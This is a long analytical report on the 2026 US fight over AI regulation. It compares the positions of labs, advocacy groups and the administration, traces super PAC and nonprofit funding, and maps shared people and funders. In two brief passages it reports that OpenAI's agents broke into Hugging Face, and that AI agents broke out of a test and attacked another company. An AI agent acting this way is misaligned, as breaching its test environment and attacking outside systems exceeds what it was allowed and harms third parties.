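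Dario Amodei went further in "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. He wrote that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*. He promised to give outside evaluators desks, badges and laptops at Anthropic, and access mostly comparable to its own risk staff's. He also wanted antitrust waivers so that rival laboratories could lawfully agree on a pace. Eight days earlier, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws had urged the laboratories to work together on this, in a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published.

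The people who endorsed the essay differed in what they supported. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that Altman promised to admit outside evaluators too, but said the next day that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or new legislation. Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed independent auditors and work on ways to pace development, but he wanted room for open-source models and did not want a handful of companies in control. Elon Musk said only "Dario is right," while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed in the right direction but the details still needed work.

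David Sacks questioned Amodei's motives. The pause campaigners who signed the November statement against Anthropic also distrusted the company, although they want a slowdown more than Sacks does.

### The positions side by side

The table shows positions as of late 2026. "Yes" and "no" refer to the proposal in the column heading, and a dash means the position is unclear or uncoded.

| | Override state AI laws | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Outside evaluators | Tighter chip export controls | Slowdown, or tools for one | Ban on superintelligence |
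|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Not without strong federal rules | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| Microsoft | – | – | – | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| Public First Action | Not without strong federal rules | – | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| Future of Life Institute | No | – | – | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| MIRI | – | – | – | – | Monitor all AI chips | Yes | Yes |
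| Leading the Future | Yes | – | No | – | – | – | – |
| Trump administration | Yes | – | – | – | No | – | – |

Some of these codes are judgement calls. Anthropic's "no" to a ban is based on a sentence in Amodei's essay that says not building the technology would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. Another coder might leave that cell blank. Public First Action gets no code for the RAISE Act because the network's spending for Alex Bores, the law's co-sponsor, supported a candidate rather than the law itself.

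OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, but it expressed support for the RAISE Act when Hochul signed it, and in July 2026 it endorsed preparing for a slowdown. Meanwhile, its president, Greg Brockman, was helping to fund the network that campaigned against Bores. A researcher would therefore put OpenAI in a different camp depending on whether they looked at its official statements or its president's political funding.

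Anthropic's position has changed too, and both companies had visible reasons to change their minds when they did. In January 2026 Amodei was still recommending transparency laws as the place to start, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). By June, Axios reports, Anthropic had become the first leading laboratory to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. Its stated reason was that its AI was writing more than 80 percent of its code and might be approaching the ability to build its own successors. OpenAI's endorsement came a week after it disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

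### Scoring agreement

A simple agreement score counts the proposals on which two organisations have both taken a position, and asks on what share of them they agree. With $n_{same}$ for matching positions and $n_{opp}$ for opposing ones:

$$S = \frac{n_{same}}{n_{same} + n_{opp}}$$

Anthropic and Leading the Future, which are in opposite camps, both have coded positions on preemption and the RAISE Act. They disagree on both issues, so their score is 0 out of 2. Anthropic and the Future of Life Institute, which are both in the safety camp, agree on preemption and a slowdown but disagree on the ban, so their score is 2 out of 3, or 0.67. If the coder leaves Anthropic's view of the ban blank, the score rises to 2 out of 2, or 1.

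The choice of pair matters even more. Anthropic and OpenAI disagree on preemption but agree on the RAISE Act, outside evaluators and preparing for a slowdown, so they score 3 out of 4, or 0.75. On these codes, Anthropic agrees more with OpenAI, its main commercial rival, than with one of the best-known safety groups. But each score rests on two to four proposals, and a critic who wanted to show either agreement or disagreement could do so by choosing the right pair.

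### Discourse network analysis

Researchers have a more systematic version of this exercise, called discourse network analysis. Leifeld (2017), in *Discourse Network Analysis*, explains how it works. Coders read newspaper articles, testimony or other texts and mark each statement with four things: who made it, which proposal or argument it concerns, whether the speaker was for or against, and the date. Software then links every pair of actors who took the same stance on the same item. The strength of the link between actors $a$ and $b$ is the number of stances they share:

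$$w(a,b) = \sum_{r} \left| N_r(a) \cap N_r(b) \right|$$

Here $r$ is a stance, either for or against, and $N_r(a)$ is the set of items on which actor $a$ takes that stance. A second network counts opposing stances in the same way. Researchers can then use other algorithms to look for clusters of actors with similar opinions, and use the dates to see whether those clusters move apart or converge.

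Leifeld warns against recording topics without stances, because that links opponents who talk about the same things. Leading the Future and Anthropic would look close if a coder noted only that both had discussed the RAISE Act. He also points out that the choice of items affects the result. Coders who record arguments for and against a single policy should expect to find two opposed blocs, largely because of that choice, while those who record many different policies may find more than two groups.

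Lemke, Trein and Varone (2024), in *Defining artificial intelligence as a policy problem*, applied the method to Germany's debate about AI from 2017 to 2019. They coded 6,421 statements from parliament, a government consultation and two newspapers. Most speakers treated AI as a matter of technology and innovation, and many ministries discussed only their own policy areas, such as health for the health ministry. The researchers coded which issues each actor raised, but not whether the actor was for or against anything. Their networks therefore show what actors paid attention to and cannot show which of them were allies.

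*What Survives Legalisation?* (Lake, 2026), a master's thesis, comes closer to measuring agreement. Lake grouped responses to the European Commission's 2020 consultation on AI by the beliefs they expressed. The groups cut across industry, civil society and public authorities, so companies and campaigners were sometimes in the same group. Lake notes that the groups describe how beliefs go together, not how organisations planned their strategy.

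Simulations are even weaker evidence. *GPS-Bench* (2026) had AI agents play governments, companies and other actors in AI policy. In one run, the agents made 74 proposals to work together and formed seven mutually agreed coalitions, including one between the simulated Anthropic and OpenAI on SB 1047. In 2024, the real OpenAI opposed that bill, while the real Anthropic said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. In another test, none of 77 coalitions included both American and Chinese actors. After the researchers told the agents to seek partners from the other country, 37 of 72 did. The instructions strongly affected who worked with whom, so such a result does not prove a real alliance.

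### Does leading the race make AI safer?

The most important overlap between the camps concerns China. According to Anthropic's announcement of its gift to Public First Action, the group shares Amodei's and the hawks' support for chip export controls. Willison (2026) reports that Amodei repeated his warning in the summer of 2026 that authoritarian governments might build stronger models than America's. Amodei also called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a company trains a model on the outputs of someone else's.

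Similar policies can have different purposes. Hawks want export controls to keep America ahead, while MIRI wants to monitor chips so that nobody, including American companies, can secretly build superintelligence. A hawk might accept monitoring Chinese chips but reject any treaty that lets foreigners inspect Nvidia's American customers.

The argument that leading the race serves safety connects these positions. Its defenders believe that someone will build very powerful AI whatever they do, and that less careful or authoritarian developers will get there first if careful ones in democracies stand aside. They argue that careful developers who lead can use some of that lead for testing and safety research before anyone catches up. Amodei calls his approach a "middle way" between not building the technology and building it recklessly fast, according to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam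 Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*. This reasoning would explain why someone who fears AI might still build it and want to stay ahead of China.

The best-known reply is that talk of a race helps to create one. Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that race rhetoric is dangerous even if no race exists, because it makes rivals look like enemies and discourages cooperation. If a race does begin, the competitors have reason to neglect safety, tension between them could lead to conflict, and the winner might gain far too much power. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), ÓhÉigeartaigh found little evidence that China's government was racing to build superintelligence, and warned that Americans who acted as though it were could provoke it into starting.

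Defenders of the lead can answer that competition no longer depends on rhetoric. The employees who signed the July letter described intense pressure on both companies and countries, and Axios reports that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are closing the gap with American ones. This is a good answer to the claim that competition is imaginary, but a weaker one to ÓhÉigeartaigh's narrower point, because Chinese companies may be competing hard for customers even if their government hasn't decided to race for superintelligence.

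Much of the disagreement is about how much export controls would lengthen America's lead and how much of that lead would be used to make AI safer. Nobody has measured either well. Suppose export controls would delay Chinese developers by 12 months, but the resulting hostility would make China invest enough to recover 5. America's lead would grow by 7 months. If China recovered 15 months instead, the controls would shorten the lead. A longer lead helps safety only if the leader uses the extra time for safety. OpenAI paused training on its most capable model for a little over two weeks in the summer of 2026, which is some evidence that a leading company will stop, but only briefly.

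The argument also fails if every laboratory applies it to itself. When several companies each think they are the careful one, each has a reason to speed up, and together they create the race they all say they fear. This is a prisoner's dilemma: each company does better by racing whatever the others do, although all would prefer that everyone slowed down. The usual remedy is an agreement that the parties can enforce, and Amodei and the state lawmakers both publicly asked for one. There is therefore a good deal of open talk about coordination among AI companies that is not evidence of a secret pact with their opponents.

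### Why agreeing on one proposal proves little

The weight of a shared position depends mostly on how common the position is. Suppose a fraction $p$ of comparable organisations supports some proposal. If two groups decide independently, the chance that both support it is $p^2$. If one simply copies the other, the chance is $p$. The likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the shared support is under copying than under independence, is therefore:

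$$\frac{p}{p^2} = \frac{1}{p}$$

If 80 percent of organisations support outside evaluators, two groups that both support them give a likelihood ratio of only 1.25 in favour of coordination, which is weak evidence. If only 5 percent support an unusual clause, the ratio for two groups that share it is 20. An investigator should therefore give much more weight to a rare shared demand than to a popular one.

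Even 20 is probably too high, because the formula assumes that the two groups have nothing in common except a possible agreement. They read the same research and react to the same events. When Altman and Amodei both called for pacing in the summer of 2026, both had just seen AI agents break out of a test and attack another company. They were also taking up an existing question. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) studied newspaper articles, social media posts and interviews with AI professionals from 2018 to 2024, and found that whether to slow down or speed up was already a central part of one of the three main debates about AI.

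Agreement on several proposals is also weaker evidence of coordination than it looks. Someone who fears losing control of AI will probably favour outside evaluators, incident reports and a slowdown for that one reason, so multiplying the likelihood ratios for the three proposals would count the same fear three times.

Disagreements over detail are sometimes more useful. In The American Conservative's cartel theory, Amodei and his rivals want an agreed slowdown to protect their position. A cartel would normally welcome legal permission to set a common pace. Amodei's antitrust waiver would have provided that permission, but Altman said publicly that OpenAI did not need to wait for it. His statement is weak evidence against the theory. The evidence would be stronger if he had opposed the waiver or refused the outside evaluators, but he did neither.

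## Tracing who funds each side

Payment records are the best public evidence that two groups share a funder, but they are easy to misread. A network may announce pledges as money raised, a nonprofit may hide the original donor, and two committees may both count the same money. An investigator should start with the records that give names, dates and amounts, then use the slower ones to fill the gaps.

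| Record | What it shows | When it appears | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Election Commission (FEC) filings | Donors to super PACs, transfers between committees, payments, spending on candidates | Spending within days; donors weeks or months later | Who gave to a nonprofit that funds a super PAC |
| State campaign filings | Much the same, for state races | Varies by state | The same, across dozens of separate systems |
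| Lobbying disclosures | Client, lobbyists, issues or bills, rounded spending | About three weeks after each quarter | Which side the client took; most public campaigning |
| Nonprofit tax returns (Form 990) | Total income and spending, officers, grants made | Up to ten and a half months after the tax year ends | Usually, the donors' names |
| Foundations' grant databases | Recipient, amount, purpose | When the funder chooses | Private gifts and investments |

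### Leading the Future's named donors

Under federal rules, groups disclose their spending much sooner than their donors. They must report outside spending of $10,000 or more within 48 hours, and $1,000 or more within 24 hours in the last 20 days before an election, according to PaidForPolitics' *Late money*. A company belonging to Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) gave Leading the Future $25 million on 22 August 2025, and the committee reported it to the FEC more than five months later, in its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026).

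That filing shows $50.1 million in contributions for 2025, plus about $200,000 in bank interest. Besides a16z's $25 million, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each, and the AI company Perplexity gave $100,000. The filing lists a16z's $25 million a second time, as $12.5 million from each of its founding partners, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, so adding up every line gives an inflated total of $75.1 million.

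In December 2025 the committee gave $5 million each to Think Big and American Mission, its Democratic and Republican arms. It had already given $500,000 to Build American AI, its nonprofit. The filing shows only that sum for the nonprofit, though a NOTUS article can be read as saying that it received $5 million too. Think Big also received $500,000 from the investor Ron Conway, and American Mission received $250,000 from a company belonging to Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data firm Palantir.

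Andreessen and Horowitz gave another $25 million in February 2026. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in Molly White's tracker of political money, put the network's total at $80.8 million in late November, but contributions from the donors it names add up to about $75.9 million. The tracker probably counted Leading the Future's first $5 million transfer to Think Big twice. In July, Citation Needed reported a total of $75.8 million.

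On the lower figure, a16z's founders and the Brockmans supplied about 99 percent of the network's reported money. They have obvious financial interests in AI policy. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* reports that a16z has billions of dollars in AI companies, and NDTV's *AI Firm Anthropic Donates $20 Million To Support AI Regulation Lobbying* reports that it is an investor in OpenAI.

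### The missing $74 million

Leading the Future said it and its affiliates had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. Outside donors gave its three super PACs about $50.9 million in that period, about $74 million less than the announced total. *AI Super PACs Are Unleashing Millions to Tilt Primaries in Their Favor* (Shaw, 2026) reported the same mismatch without explaining it.

Pledges could account for most of it. The Brockmans had promised a second $25 million for 2026, and a16z's founders paid their second $25 million that February. If the network counted both as raised in 2025, about $24 million is still unexplained. The network also said it had about $70 million in cash at the end of the year, when its three super PACs reported a combined total of roughly $50 million. The other $20 million was presumably somewhere that does not report to the FEC, most likely at Build American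 AI. The $24 million and $20 million are close enough to make this explanation plausible, but outsiders can't confirm it because the nonprofit does not have to name its donors.

By April 2026 the network claimed more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. After the election, NDTV Profit described the $140 million as "committed", which also suggests that the total included pledges.

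The Brockmans' second $25 million never came. The committee had said in February that it would arrive in the first quarter, but they had paid nothing more by the end of June. That month, Brockman told OpenAI staff on Slack that he had no plans to give more and felt terrible about the distraction, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). The public learned of his decision on 30 September, when the New York Times reported it. In October, Conway also distanced himself from the network and said through a spokesperson that he would not donate again.

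Brockman gave a separate $25 million to MAGA Inc., Donald Trump's super PAC, in the second half of 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman donates $25 million to Trump's MAGA Inc*. This donation doesn't count as funding for an AI advocacy group, though it may have helped him gain favour with an administration that wants light regulation.

### Public First and its undisclosed donors

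Public First Action is a nonprofit, so most public information about its income comes from the group itself and Anthropic. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026 and was still its only disclosed donor in April. Its three super PACs do report their donors. Public First, the bipartisan one, raised about $3.4 million in the second quarter, including $1 million from Dario Amodei and more than $2 million from employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. Public First passed $3.3 million to Jobs and Democracy, the Democratic super PAC. Defending Our Values, the Republican one, had reported gifts of $1,000 to $100,000 from a few employees of Anthropic and Adobe.

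Jobs and Democracy also received nearly $10 million that quarter from Public First Action, a nonprofit that does not name its donors. That was about three quarters of the money Jobs and Democracy received from the rest of the network.

Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed in April that Anthropic had barred Public First from using the company's $20 million to influence federal elections. Many reporters had assumed the money would pay for election advertisements. Anthropic disclosed the restriction only when Transformer asked whether the gift complied with a law against political contributions by government contractors. Transformer thought the confusion had probably helped Public First, because politicians believed it had a rich company behind its campaigns.

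The restriction is also looser than it sounds, because it may allow Anthropic's money to pay for some advertisements that praise politicians. Public First Action ran an advertisement praising Representative Josh Gottheimer and asking voters to call him about AI safeguards. Such an advertisement does not tell anyone how to vote, so tax law does not necessarily treat it as political activity.

News reports conflict over how much of Public First Action's income comes from Anthropic. On 30 June the group said it had raised more than $80 million. Scripps News reported that half of the $80 million came from Anthropic. But a person familiar with the matter told Axios that the company had given nothing since its first $20 million (*AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*). If so, Anthropic's share at the end of June was at most 25 percent.

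Anthropic (2026) announced a second $20 million on 21 July, with the same ban on election use. Scripps probably got its figure of half by dividing Anthropic's new total of $40 million by the group's old total of $80 million. Counting the July gift in both totals gives a share of at most 40 percent. Half would be right only if the $80 million already included the July gift as a pledge, and no FEC filing can show whether it did.

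If the Axios source is right, donors whom the group has not named gave it more than $60 million by the end of June. Critics who say that a few rich donors secretly fund safety advocacy are right that these donors are undisclosed, but nobody can tell from the record whether they are a few billionaires or hundreds of software engineers. Leading the Future's network has disclosed the donors of about $76 million. On the available records, Public First's network is less transparent, although Build American AI discloses no more about its donors than Public First Action does.

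### What the election totals include

After the election, Public First said that it had put more than $63 million into the midterms, while Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit. The $63 million figure is hard to reconcile with tax law. A 501(c)(4) may not make election work its primary activity, which lawyers usually take to mean that election work must stay below half of the group's spending. If Public First Action supplied the whole $63 million and all of it went to election work, the group would need to spend more than $126 million overall. It may have raised much more after June, its super PACs may have found large donors of their own, or the figure may include issue advertisements like the one about Gottheimer.

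Leading the Future's totals also vary with what people count. White's tracker shows $37.3 million in independent expenditures, the federal term for spending for or against a candidate without the candidate's involvement. The higher figure may include state races and other costs.

Guardrails Alliance is a separate and much smaller super PAC, founded by Democratic organisers and backed by technology workers. It had nearly $400,000 at the end of June. In July, OpenAI employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for it, while OpenAI's president was the best-known individual donor to the other side. Readers can therefore infer little about OpenAI's policy from a campaign filing that lists it as a donor's employer. OpenAI said in June that no outside political group spoke for it.

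Other political spending was much larger. The cryptocurrency industry's Fairshake spent $166 million on the midterms, and Elon Musk spent more than $445 million. By June, 17 committees had raised over $237 million, according to *Tracking Big Tech's AI Super PACs* (2026) by the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies.

Some donor records are published too late for voters to use. Leading the Future's network created a fourth super PAC, Building the Future, which began advertising in mid-October. By 1 December it had spent $2.51 million supporting a Senate candidate, but the latest donor figures on Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) ran only to 30 September and showed that it had raised nothing. The super PAC's next regular report was due on 3 December, a month after the vote.

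Political operatives can exploit this delay. International Business Times UK's *A McCarthy-Linked Nonprofit Quietly Bankrolled 'Liberal' Pop-Up PACs* describes committees with progressive names that spent in Democratic primaries before filings linked them to a Republican-funded nonprofit. Building the Future is a much milder case because its connection to its network was public.

Records of where the money went can be incomplete too. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) analysed both networks' filings for The Intercept. According to a second-hand summary, Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), the investigation found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleged that this broke disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment. The allegation is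 about who received the money, so it wouldn't reveal a hidden donor even if it were true.

### State campaigns and lobbying

An investigator who looked only at federal filings would miss much of Meta's political money. According to the Los Angeles Times, the company planned to put $20 million into a California super PAC and $45 million into its American Technology Excellence Project, both for state contests. These were announced plans, so they should be counted separately from money spent. The $65 million total is more than either AI network says it spent on the midterms, and Meta has a direct interest in state rules on AI.

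Leading the Future also gave $3 million to American Mission Florida, a state committee, in early 2026. The transfer appears in the FEC filing, but an investigator needs Florida's records to see what the committee did with the money.

Lobbying reports are more useful for comparing companies. For 2024, Meta reported spending about $24 million on federal lobbying, OpenAI about $1.8 million and Anthropic about $0.7 million. Meta's total includes lobbying on other subjects, such as privacy and children's safety, and the reports don't divide it by subject. Companies also round their figures, and they can leave out most advertising aimed at the public.

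Lobbying reports usually name a bill but not the company's position on it. Shaw gives the example of Anthropic, which lobbied in 2024 to loosen SB 1047, California's AI safety bill. A researcher who saw only that a company with a reputation for safety had lobbied on the bill might easily assume it wanted the bill to be stricter. Letters to legislators are often better evidence of what a company wanted.

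### The philanthropists behind safety groups

Safety groups had money long before Public First existed, most of it from philanthropists. Form 990 is the best public record of this funding, but it often doesn't reveal donors' names. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) publishes the names of donors to private foundations, but not to most other charities. Since 2020, 501(c)(4) groups have not had to give the IRS most donors' names. Any nonprofit that makes substantial grants must list the American organisations that received them, so an investigator can sometimes find an unnamed donor by reading the donor's own return. This doesn't work for gifts from individuals, who file no such return. If Public First Action reports by calendar year, its return covering money received in 2026 could come as late as November 2027.

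Grant databases are quicker and easier to use. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, publishes many of its grants with the recipient, amount and purpose. Its main funders are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving has spent several hundred million dollars on risks from advanced AI since the mid-2010s, much of it on technical research and training. Jaan Tallinn gives partly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which publishes lists of the grants it recommends.

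The Future of Life Institute received the largest known gift. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it tokens that it converted into roughly $665 million. That is almost nine times what Leading the Future's super PACs have reported receiving from donors. But the institute also works on nuclear weapons and biotechnology, can spread the money over many years, and may not support candidates because it is a charity.

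Which side looks richer depends on the kind of spending. Meta spends far more on lobbying than a typical safety group's whole budget, and it can also pay for state campaigns. But safety philanthropists have put more into research and advocacy organisations than Leading the Future's super PACs have raised. Adding these sums together would be misleading, because a grant to study how AI models work does not buy the same thing as an attack advertisement.

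The balance of funding may soon shift. *The Flood*, a 2026 commentary by Leicht, predicted that employees of AI companies would become very rich when their firms went public and that many would spend money on safety policy. Leicht worried that too few organisations were ready to use that money. Anthropic's stock-market debut in November began to test the prediction. The debut also makes conflicts of interest more common, since a donor whose fortune is in Anthropic shares can support AI regulation out of real fear and still gain if the rules hurt Anthropic's competitors more than Anthropic.

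### Who has money on both sides

None of the donors named above is reported as giving to both election networks. This is only modest evidence against common sponsorship, because each network includes a nonprofit that can keep its donors secret. When investments and older grants are included, several people have ties both to safety work and to either AI development or the race with China.

| Funder | Money for safety work | Money for laboratories or competition with China |
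|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | ControlAI and many other safety groups; co-founded the Future of Life Institute | Led Anthropic's 2021 investment round; early investor in DeepMind |
| Dustin Moskovitz | Coefficient Giving's grants | Invested in Anthropic in 2021; Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017 |
| Eric Schmidt, former head of Google | Research on AI safety | Invested in Anthropic in 2021; funds the Special Competitive Studies Project, which promotes American technological leadership over China |
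| Elon Musk | Gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015 | Helped fund OpenAI; founded xAI |

Schmidt comes closest to funding both camps, although his safety money goes mostly to research, not to campaigns for a slowdown. The other three have donated to safety work and also invested in or given grants to companies that build AI. That is a conflict of interest, but owning part of an AI company is not the same as paying for race advocacy. Moskovitz reportedly moved his Anthropic shares into a nonprofit vehicle in 2025, which would reduce his personal gain but not remove his interest in the company's success.

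Microsoft and Nvidia have also invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, whose leaders and staff fund opposing election networks. They already owned stakes in OpenAI when they announced investments in Anthropic of up to $5 billion and $10 billion, respectively, in November 2025. An investor can buy shares in rivals because it doesn't know which will win, so these holdings are weak evidence that anyone is managing the political fight.

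### What a shared funder proves

Sharing a funder is common in a small field, so it is weak evidence of coordination within one camp. Suppose one philanthropist supports 60 percent of all safety groups. If the groups found their funders independently, two chosen at random would both have his support 36 percent of the time:

$$0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$$

Even if groups that he secretly coordinated always shared his funding, finding the shared grant would multiply the odds of coordination over independence by at most $1/0.36$, or about 2.8. A major donor to both Public First and Leading the Future would be much more surprising and would deserve a serious investigation.

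To find out whether a shared funder has steered both groups, an investigator can ask:

- How much of each group's budget did the funder supply, and could the group survive without it?
- What conditions came with the money?
- Would the group's proposals make the funder's investments more valuable or less?
- Has the group ever opposed the funder's interests, and did it lose its money afterwards?

The answers to the last two questions make Tallinn's support for ControlAI look less suspicious. A ban on superintelligence would probably reduce the value of a company trying to build very powerful AI. ControlAI's leaders also signed November's statement against Anthropic, as did Max Tegmark, whose institute Tallinn co-founded. If Tallinn wanted to protect Anthropic, these grants were a poor way to do it. He could still influence these groups in other ways, for example by funding those whose ideas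 he already likes.

Transformer's publisher, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, has received money from Coefficient Giving, which gives readers a reason to check Transformer's coverage for bias towards safety groups. But Transformer revealed the restriction on Anthropic's gift and called for AI safety PACs to disclose their donors, so it seems able to embarrass groups that its funders probably like.

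The case for influence is stronger with Anthropic and Public First Action. The company may have supplied as much as 40 percent of the group's money by late July, and the two agree on chip exports and preemption. Anthropic's only public condition limits how the group may spend the money, not what it may advocate. But the group can guess what would upset such a large donor without being told. The same is true of Leading the Future, where a16z's founders have supplied about two thirds of the reported money. Each network has good reason to avoid offending its largest known donor, and those donors are on opposite sides of the fight over state AI laws.

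## Mapping shared people and institutions

People, like money, can connect two advocacy groups. Someone who works for both, or moves from one to the other, may carry plans and contacts along with ideas. The Stanford Review's case against safety groups and Johnston's case against their critics both rely partly on such links. But a list of links is hard to interpret without knowing how much control each one gives and how many to expect by chance.

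### Recording who worked where

Researchers call a record of who belongs to which organisations an affiliation network. Each entry should give one person, one organisation, the type of tie, its start and end dates, and the source. Two organisations are then connected by the people they share. If $b_{ik}$ is 1 when person $i$ has a tie to organisation $k$ and 0 otherwise, the number of people that organisations $k$ and $l$ share is:

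$$s_{kl} = \sum_i b_{ik}\, b_{il}$$

An old job adds as much to this sum as a current one, so dates matter. Remco Zwetsloot, for example, worked at OpenAI as a contractor for a few months, helped launch a Georgetown University think tank in 2019, and later co-founded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology experts in government. A network map without dates would connect OpenAI to Horizon through him, although he left OpenAI years before Horizon existed. Counting simultaneous and successive ties separately is safer.

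Family ties connect people to each other, so they belong in a separate list from ties between people and institutions. A researcher who records a husband's board seat as his wife's creates a false tie between her and the institution.

Any such network will have gaps. Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy* explains that the funder (now called Coefficient Giving) generally stopped publishing its staff's personal ties to grantees in August 2017 and removed most of its older disclosures, partly to protect people's privacy. Finding few personal ties in its later grant records therefore doesn't show that few existed.

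### Ranking ties by control

The table ranks ties roughly from most control to least.

| Tie | What it allows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running an organisation | Deciding its budget, staff and message | Josh Vlasto and Zac Moffatt at Leading the Future |
| Board seat | Voting on major decisions, including who runs it | Holden Karnofsky at OpenAI from 2017 |
| Job or contract | The employer or client gives the orders | SM4, a marketing agency, working for Build American AI |
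| Fellowship with outside funding | Access to the host's work, under the host's supervision | Horizon fellows in Senate offices |
| Advisory role | Giving advice that the organisation may ignore | Dario Amodei advising Open Philanthropy in 2017 |
| Family or shared home | Trust and private contact, but no formal power | Karnofsky and the Amodei siblings |
| Former job | Contacts and knowledge that go out of date | Zwetsloot and OpenAI |

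A shared person's role also affects which organisation can influence the other. Directors have power over an organisation, and the organisation has power over its employees. A funder may therefore be able to influence a group if one of the funder's officers sits on the group's board, but probably not if a junior employee of the group once worked for the funder.

Influence weakens along a chain. Open Philanthropy paid Horizon, Horizon paid a fellow, and the fellow advised a senator. If each of these three links had a 50 percent chance of passing on the funder's wishes, the chance that they reached the senator would be $0.5^3$, or 12.5 percent. The real chances are unknown, but a critic who connects a billionaire to a senator this way should explain what happens at each step.

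### Fellows in Congress

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) is the best-known investigation of people on the safety side. It reported that Open Philanthropy was paying, through Horizon, the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The three senators working most closely with Majority Leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow who worked on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to license advanced AI, had a Horizon fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

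Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that experts funded by Open Philanthropy would promote licensing rules that only the largest companies could meet. Raji also wanted Congress to focus on present harms such as bias, so she was competing with the funder for lawmakers' attention.

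Open Philanthropy's spokesperson replied that it had played no active part in screening, training or placing fellows, and that money did not motivate it or its grantees. Zwetsloot said Horizon pursued no particular policy goals and did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. He later told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon refused money from donors who wanted to influence specific policies (*Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, 2023). Two of the senators' offices said the senators made their own decisions, and a third said its fellow worked mainly on biotechnology.

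The denial of screening is the weakest of these replies. Politico found a 2022 Open Philanthropy document saying that the programme would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks. It also said that the programme valued ideological diversity and didn't expect any particular worldview. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether the senator's fellow was working on the licensing plan.

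Fellowships are also a normal way for outsiders to supply Congress with expertise. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia helped pay for six AI fellows through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Anyone who considers Horizon's fellows agents of their funder should judge these six the same way.

A later investigation shows how hard it is to assign fellows to a camp. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Two fellows elsewhere in government had worked on export controls. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill to give American buyers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. His office did not answer when asked whether the fellow had helped with it. Chip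 controls have supporters in both camps, so a fellow's work on them reveals little about which camp's agenda it served.

Horizon's donors also include the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. If it belongs to Joe Lonsdale, who backed Leading the Future, he has helped pay for a programme that critics call a safety front. The surname alone doesn't prove that the fund is his, so a researcher should confirm who controls it before recording the connection.

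An email that Politico obtained is stronger evidence than the placements because it documents an action. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott of RAND, a think tank, circulated a detailed proposal for licensing AI. He wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff and asked recipients to keep it and his name off the public internet. Open Philanthropy had given RAND $5.5 million for AI research that month. RAND said that Alstott wanted privacy because the proposal was unfinished, and that funders did not influence RAND's conclusions.

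The email shows private work to promote a policy, but it contains no instruction from the funder. Two months later Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, publicly opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". His opposition counts against the theory that the network existed to win Anthropic a protective licence.

### Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic

In 2017 Open Philanthropy openly sought influence over OpenAI, then a nonprofit. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) explains that its executive director, Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board as part of the $30 million grant. He and another director would oversee safety and governance, and he planned to visit about once a week. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership, and less from the work the money would fund.

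The same page disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic.

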